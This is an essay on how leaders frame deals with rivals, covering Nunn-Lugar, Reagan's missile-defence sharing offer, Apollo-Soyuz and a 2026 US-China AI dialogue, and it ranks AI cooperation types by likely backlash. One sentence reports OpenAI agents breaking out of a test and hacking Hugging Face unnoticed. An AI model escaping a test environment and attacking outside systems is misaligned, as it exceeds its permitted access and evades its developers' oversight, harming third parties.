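Some deals with a rival got through Congress and did little political harm to the leaders who made them. Those leaders usually relied on how they described the deal, the order in which each side had to act, or limits on what the rival could learn.

### How Nunn-Lugar replaced a failed aid proposal

After hardliners in Moscow tried and failed to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, American politicians began to worry about who would control the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons if the country broke up. That autumn two Democrats, Les Aspin and Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committees of the House and Senate, proposed spending up to a billion dollars of the defence budget on aid to the Soviets. On 5 November, Harris Wofford unexpectedly won a Senate seat in Pennsylvania by campaigning on problems at home. Few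 members of Congress wanted to vote for foreign aid during a weak economy, and Aspin and Nunn withdrew the proposal about a week later.

Nunn then worked with Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican, on a narrower bill. They invited other senators to breakfast, where the Harvard physicist Ashton Carter explained how Soviet weapons might go astray. On 25 November the Senate approved the bill by 86 to 8. The amount and purpose of the weapons money in the table come from *The Nunn-Lugar program*.

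| | Aspin–Nunn proposal | Nunn–Lugar act |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Up to $1 billion | Up to $400 million for weapons |
| Main purpose | Food, medicine and help for arms factories switching to civilian goods | Moving, storing and destroying nuclear weapons |
| Main sponsors | Two Democrats | A Democrat and a Republican |
| Result | Withdrawn | Passed within two weeks |

Both versions of the bill would have taken the money from the defence budget, but the later one let senators tell voters they were paying to get rid of weapons aimed at the United States. It was also easier to support because it had a Republican sponsor and cost less.

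It is hard to say how much the new description mattered by itself, because Ukraine was about to vote for independence, which also made the danger look closer by late November. Much of the story comes from the participants, who had reason to believe they were persuasive, though Soskis (2013), in *Nunn-Lugar Report*, found their testimonials among the most helpful sources on the act's origins. Still, many of the senators who voted for the bill had shown little interest in the earlier proposal, and the threat had not changed completely in two weeks.

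According to the Arms Control Association's *Nunn Lugar's Unfinished Agenda*, the programme cost less than $3 billion in its first seven years, and Congress sometimes expanded it and sometimes cut it. During the 1990s Congress stopped it from paying for housing for former Soviet officers and for job retraining. These projects arguably made the region safer, but they looked like the foreign aid that members had rejected in 1991.

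Critics at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that the Nunn-Lugar programme had become a Pentagon bureaucracy and had achieved relatively little. Early spending was slow, but by the end of 1996 Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had no nuclear weapons left, and the National Security Archive considers the programme key to that result. Supporters could also point to destroyed missiles and silos, which protected the programme from criticism better than slogans could.

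Nunn-Lugar was much easier to defend than most technology sharing. The former Soviet republics received money, secure containers and equipment for cutting up missiles, none of which would help them build better weapons. Russia was also much weaker than the Soviet Union had been, and the programme left it with fewer missiles.

### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

President Ronald Reagan tried to present missile defence as a benefit to both sides. In March 1983 he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on stopping nuclear missiles in flight. Six days later he told reporters that a future president could offer the finished system to the Soviet Union to show that neither country still needed its missiles.

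Reagan had been a fierce anti-communist for decades, so he should have had the hawk's advantage found in survey experiments. Walter Mondale, his opponent in the 1984 election, was more conciliatory towards Moscow but attacked the offer from the hawkish side. In their second debate, Mondale said the research would involve America's most advanced computers and engineering, and that sharing it with the Soviets was a non-starter. Reagan won 49 states two weeks later, so the offer did not ruin him. But he had nothing to hand over yet, so voters never had to judge an actual transfer.

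Reagan's own officials also disliked the idea. In 1987 Kenneth Adelman, who ran the government's arms control agency, warned him that it would be the largest transfer of technology the Western world had ever known. At the time, Congress was preparing sanctions on Toshiba for selling the Soviets a few milling machines.

Gorbachev did not believe the offer. At their summit in Reykjavik in October 1986, he told Reagan that the United States would not even share oil equipment, machine tools or dairy machinery. Reagan's strict export controls reassured Americans that he was tough on Moscow, but they also gave Moscow good evidence that he, or the officials around him, would never go through with the offer.

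### Making the rival act first

Before a country could receive money under the Nunn-Lugar act, the president had to certify that it was committed to investing substantial resources of its own, letting Americans verify that weapons were destroyed, and not reusing their nuclear material in new warheads. Legislators who doubted Moscow's intentions could say that the safeguards came before the spending. Senator Vandenberg had wanted the same assurance about atomic information in 1945.

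Dividing a deal into stages also limits the political damage if the rival cheats. Suppose a leader would lose 20 points of approval if the rival misused a package of technology. If the leader sends it in four equal parts and the rival misuses the first, the leader might lose only 5 points and could cancel the other three parts.

But sharing technology in stages has drawbacks. A rival that mainly wants the last part has a strong incentive to behave well until that part arrives. Each part also gives opponents another opportunity to object. If each of four parts independently has a 10 per cent chance of causing a scandal, the chance of at least one scandal is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent.

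Leaders can also begin with something uncontroversial. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, suggested that Trump and Xi might start with farm trade, which is much simpler than AI or chips, to show results and build trust. Soybean sales would probably please voters in farming states, but it is less clear that they would make those voters more willing to share AI.

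### Limiting what the rival can learn

In July 1975 an American Apollo spacecraft docked with a Soviet Soyuz in orbit, and the crews visited each other. Nixon and the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin had agreed to the flight in May 1972. Both countries had already docked their own spacecraft, but their mechanisms did not fit together. In each design, one craft pushed a probe into a matching cone on the other.

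The engineers agreed on a new ring with guide plates and latches, identical on both sides, and specified the dimensions and forces where the two rings would meet. Each country then designed and built its own machinery behind the ring, so neither had to give the other its design. The Americans absorbed the shock of contact with hydraulic devices, while the Soviets used an electromechanical system.

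Apollo's cabin contained pure oxygen at low pressure, while the Soyuz normally had ordinary air at sea-level pressure. The Americans built an airlock module to go between the two spacecraft, so neither country had to redesign its cabin.

Critics still called the flight a giveaway. They argued that Soviet engineers would learn from working with NASA, even if they never saw an American blueprint, and that the flight let the Soviet Union appear as an equal in space after it had lost the race to the Moon. The first complaint had some merit, because engineers who spend three years solving problems together learn how the other side manages a project. But the Americans also learned from Soviet officials, who explained the accident that killed three cosmonauts in 1971 and let American astronauts visit their long-secret launch site.

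The common docking ring protected American technology fairly well, but the project remained vulnerable to a change in relations between the two countries. After the flight, they did not dock spacecraft again for twenty years. Reagan let the space agreement behind the project expire in 1982, after Moscow supported the imposition of martial law in Poland.

An earlier nuclear case involved even less risk of a leak. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. As Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) explain in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, the early devices were simple enough for the Americans to describe without revealing anything sensitive about their weapons. Both countries also clearly gained from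 preventing an accidental nuclear explosion.

American officials later refused to share the devices with Pakistan. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), they feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at a higher state of readiness if it had better control over them. Technology that makes a weapon safer can make its owner more willing to use it, and limiting leaks does not reduce that risk.

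### The US–China AI dialogue of 2026

Trump and Xi used some of the same methods in their talks on AI. In late September 2026, after their summit in Washington, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The Chinese foreign ministry called it the "China-US AI Dialogue", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence", and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use it. The difference in names is minor, but it let each government describe the talks to its own public in its preferred terms.

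The leaders also agreed to open a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear what would count as an incident or what each side would have to report. A stolen model, an AI-assisted break-in and a market crash might all qualify. Leaving the term undefined made the agreement easier to reach and harder to criticize, but it could make the channel much less useful in an emergency.

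A warning also depends on somebody noticing the incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked another American company, Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times reported that OpenAI did not know until Hugging Face alerted it. If the victim had been Chinese, the American government might have had nothing to pass on until Beijing complained.

Officials in Washington stressed the limits of the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the lead American official in the talks, defended them in a speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said Americans should have no illusions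 about their differences with China, but that talking could prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. He also expected the governments to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, carried only a more general remark by Xi about ensuring that AI "remains under human control".

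An unwritten understanding gives opponents no text to criticize and avoids the congressional vote that a binding limit on military AI might require. But officials on each side can remember an unwritten promise differently, and neither government can easily accuse the other of breaking it. Joe Biden and Xi had reached a narrower agreement in 2024 that humans would control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

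Bessent insisted that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. It gave China no chips or models, but it does affect military competition, because keeping humans involved could slow decisions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces wanted AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries. Slower decisions might be good for both countries, but an army that obeyed the rule could be at a disadvantage if the other cheated.

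The administration also combined cooperation with toughness. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced AI chips, including Chinese companies' remote use of chips in other countries. Bessent's own department helped write the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The tightening resembles the "ratification premium" that an agreement may require of a conciliatory leader. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, although Xi still gave Trump an unusually warm welcome and promised more cooperation on AI.

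### Trump's doubts and the Democrats' letter

Trump supported his own dialogue hesitantly. In September he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI. His advisers disagreed about whether to negotiate with China at all, and senior officials doubted that anyone could verify or enforce an agreement, according to the Los Angeles Times. In Shenzhen he again promised to oppose any "globalist regulation" of AI, but Fox News reported that he said both he and Xi wanted regulations.

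These statements are hard to reconcile as policy, but they may have been useful politically. A president who keeps saying he wants to beat China is difficult to attack for agreeing to a hotline. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more freedom to approve the talks.

Some Democrats wanted him to go further. On 18 September, a week before the summit, 29 House Democrats urged Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio to hold a sustained dialogue with China about AI safety, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026). The signers wanted four things:

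- common safety standards and "red lines"
- a permanent channel for emergencies
- action to stop advanced AI from spreading to third parties
- conversations between American and Chinese researchers about AI safety

Trump agreed to the emergency channel a week after 29 Democrats sent their letter, so the signers would find it awkward to call the channel a giveaway. This gave him some protection, though they were only a small part of their party. Moolenaar sent Trump a letter warning against concessions on the same day as theirs.

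The researchers' conversations would probably attract the most criticism, because the Select Committee has spent years attacking scientific ties with China. The Biden administration had already excluded AI from its science agreement with Beijing. None of the Democrats' four requests involved sharing chips or models.

The dialogue also survived the Nvidia scandal, although Jensen Huang lost his job only a week before the Shenzhen meeting. None of the three chip measures in the defence package applied to the talks, which suggests that legislators distinguish between selling China hardware and talking to it about safety. But the talks had produced so little by then that opponents had hardly anything to stop.

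### Which safety work rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues examined this question in more technical detail. They considered four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. The work could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal other secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a weakness in shared software. They then judged how serious these risks were in four areas of research.

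They thought two areas were relatively suitable for cooperation. One was verification, meaning ways to check claims such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. This need not reveal how the model works. The other was writing common protocols, such as a standard definition of an AI incident, which mostly puts existing knowledge into an agreed form.

Testing methods were riskier. To find out whether a model can help with a cyberattack, testers need to draw out its best performance, and the same techniques can improve its performance in ordinary use. Bucknall and colleagues cite telling a model to "think step by step", which testers found useful and some developers later built into their products. A developer who wants a model to have a dangerous ability can also use a good test of that ability to measure progress. Shared computing infrastructure was risky because a data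 centre built for safety research can also train other models.

RAND similarly recommended that the United States start with risk management and incident reporting instead of technical work. It noted that all three of China's AI regulations then in force required some form of incident reporting, so American officials might learn from China's experience. An exchange is easier to defend when the United States also gains from it.

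RAND also warned that safety research can have unexpected uses. Scientists who study the inner workings of models to make them safer have sometimes found ways to build more efficient ones, which could especially help Chinese developers because they have fewer advanced chips. RAND accepted that Chinese researchers would discover most of this anyway, but thought a lead of even a few months might matter if progress became much faster.

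Neither RAND nor Bucknall and colleagues tried to measure political reactions, and a technically safe project can still look bad to the public. For example, Chinese inspectors might have to visit an American data centre to verify a claim about computing power. Even if they learned very little, opponents could use photographs of the visit to attack the project. Developing the verification methods in public and using remote checks where possible would reduce this problem.

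### Five kinds of AI cooperation, ranked by likely backlash

The table ranks five kinds of cooperation from least to most likely to provoke a backlash in the United States. No experiment has compared the five, so the order is a judgement based on earlier disputes, polls and technical risks.

| Cooperation | What China would gain | Could the United States take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | News of an accident or attack | It could stop sending warnings |
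| Testing methods | Better ways to find out what a model can do | Not the methods already shared |
| Joint safety research | New techniques and contact with American specialists | Not what Chinese researchers had learned |
| Computing power | The ability to train and run more models | It could cut off access to a shared data centre, but not retrieve models trained there |
| Joint training of an advanced model | The model, and knowledge of how to make the next one | No |

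Incident warnings come first because they give China little that it could use to build AI and because voters already understand the Cold War hotline. They still carry some political risk. If American officials told Beijing about a dangerous failure before telling Congress, legislators would want to know why.

Testing methods rank next if the exchange covers only general practices, such as which risks to test for and when. Bessent's phrase "best practices" suggests this, but it could also cover the tests themselves. Sharing detailed tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons would probably provoke at least as strong a reaction as joint safety research.

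Joint safety research involves the kind of contact between specialists that got Hughes and Loral into trouble in the 1990s. But most voters support its purpose, so it should be easier to defend than sharing computing power.

Computing power is physical, easy to count and already controversial. Most voters in the American Compass survey opposed selling China any AI chips. A shared data centre in a third country might be more acceptable than selling chips, because its operators could monitor how people used the chips and shut them off, though the public might not notice the difference.

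Joint training comes last because it would transfer a finished product and the skill to make another. It would also combine most of the other risks, since the engineers would need to share computing power, methods and tests. Opponents could describe it briefly and accurately, which would make it easy to attack.

### When a good description hides the cost

A serious objection to relying on description is that leaders who win approval by hiding a deal's risks may face a worse scandal when those risks come to light. Eisenhower left plutonium out of his 1953 speech, and Carter had to deal with the consequences. Reagan approved the Chinese launches simply as a way to get satellites into orbit, which left nobody prepared for the later scandal over what engineers discussed when the rockets failed.

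The AI dialogue carries the same danger. If officials gave China sensitive tests and called them best practices, critics could later attack both the transfer and the reassuring label. The understanding on human control might cause a similar backlash if reporters discovered that Trump had promised more in private than Bessent described.

Being frank about the drawbacks would reduce this risk but make the deal harder to approve. Suppose, hypothetically, that a frank description carries a 30 per cent chance of losing 10 points of approval now, an expected loss of 3 points. A flattering description carries a 10 per cent chance of losing 10 points now and a 20 per cent chance of losing 20 points several years later, an expected loss of 1 point now and 4 later. The flattering description is worse overall, but a president who will have left office by then may consider only the immediate loss.
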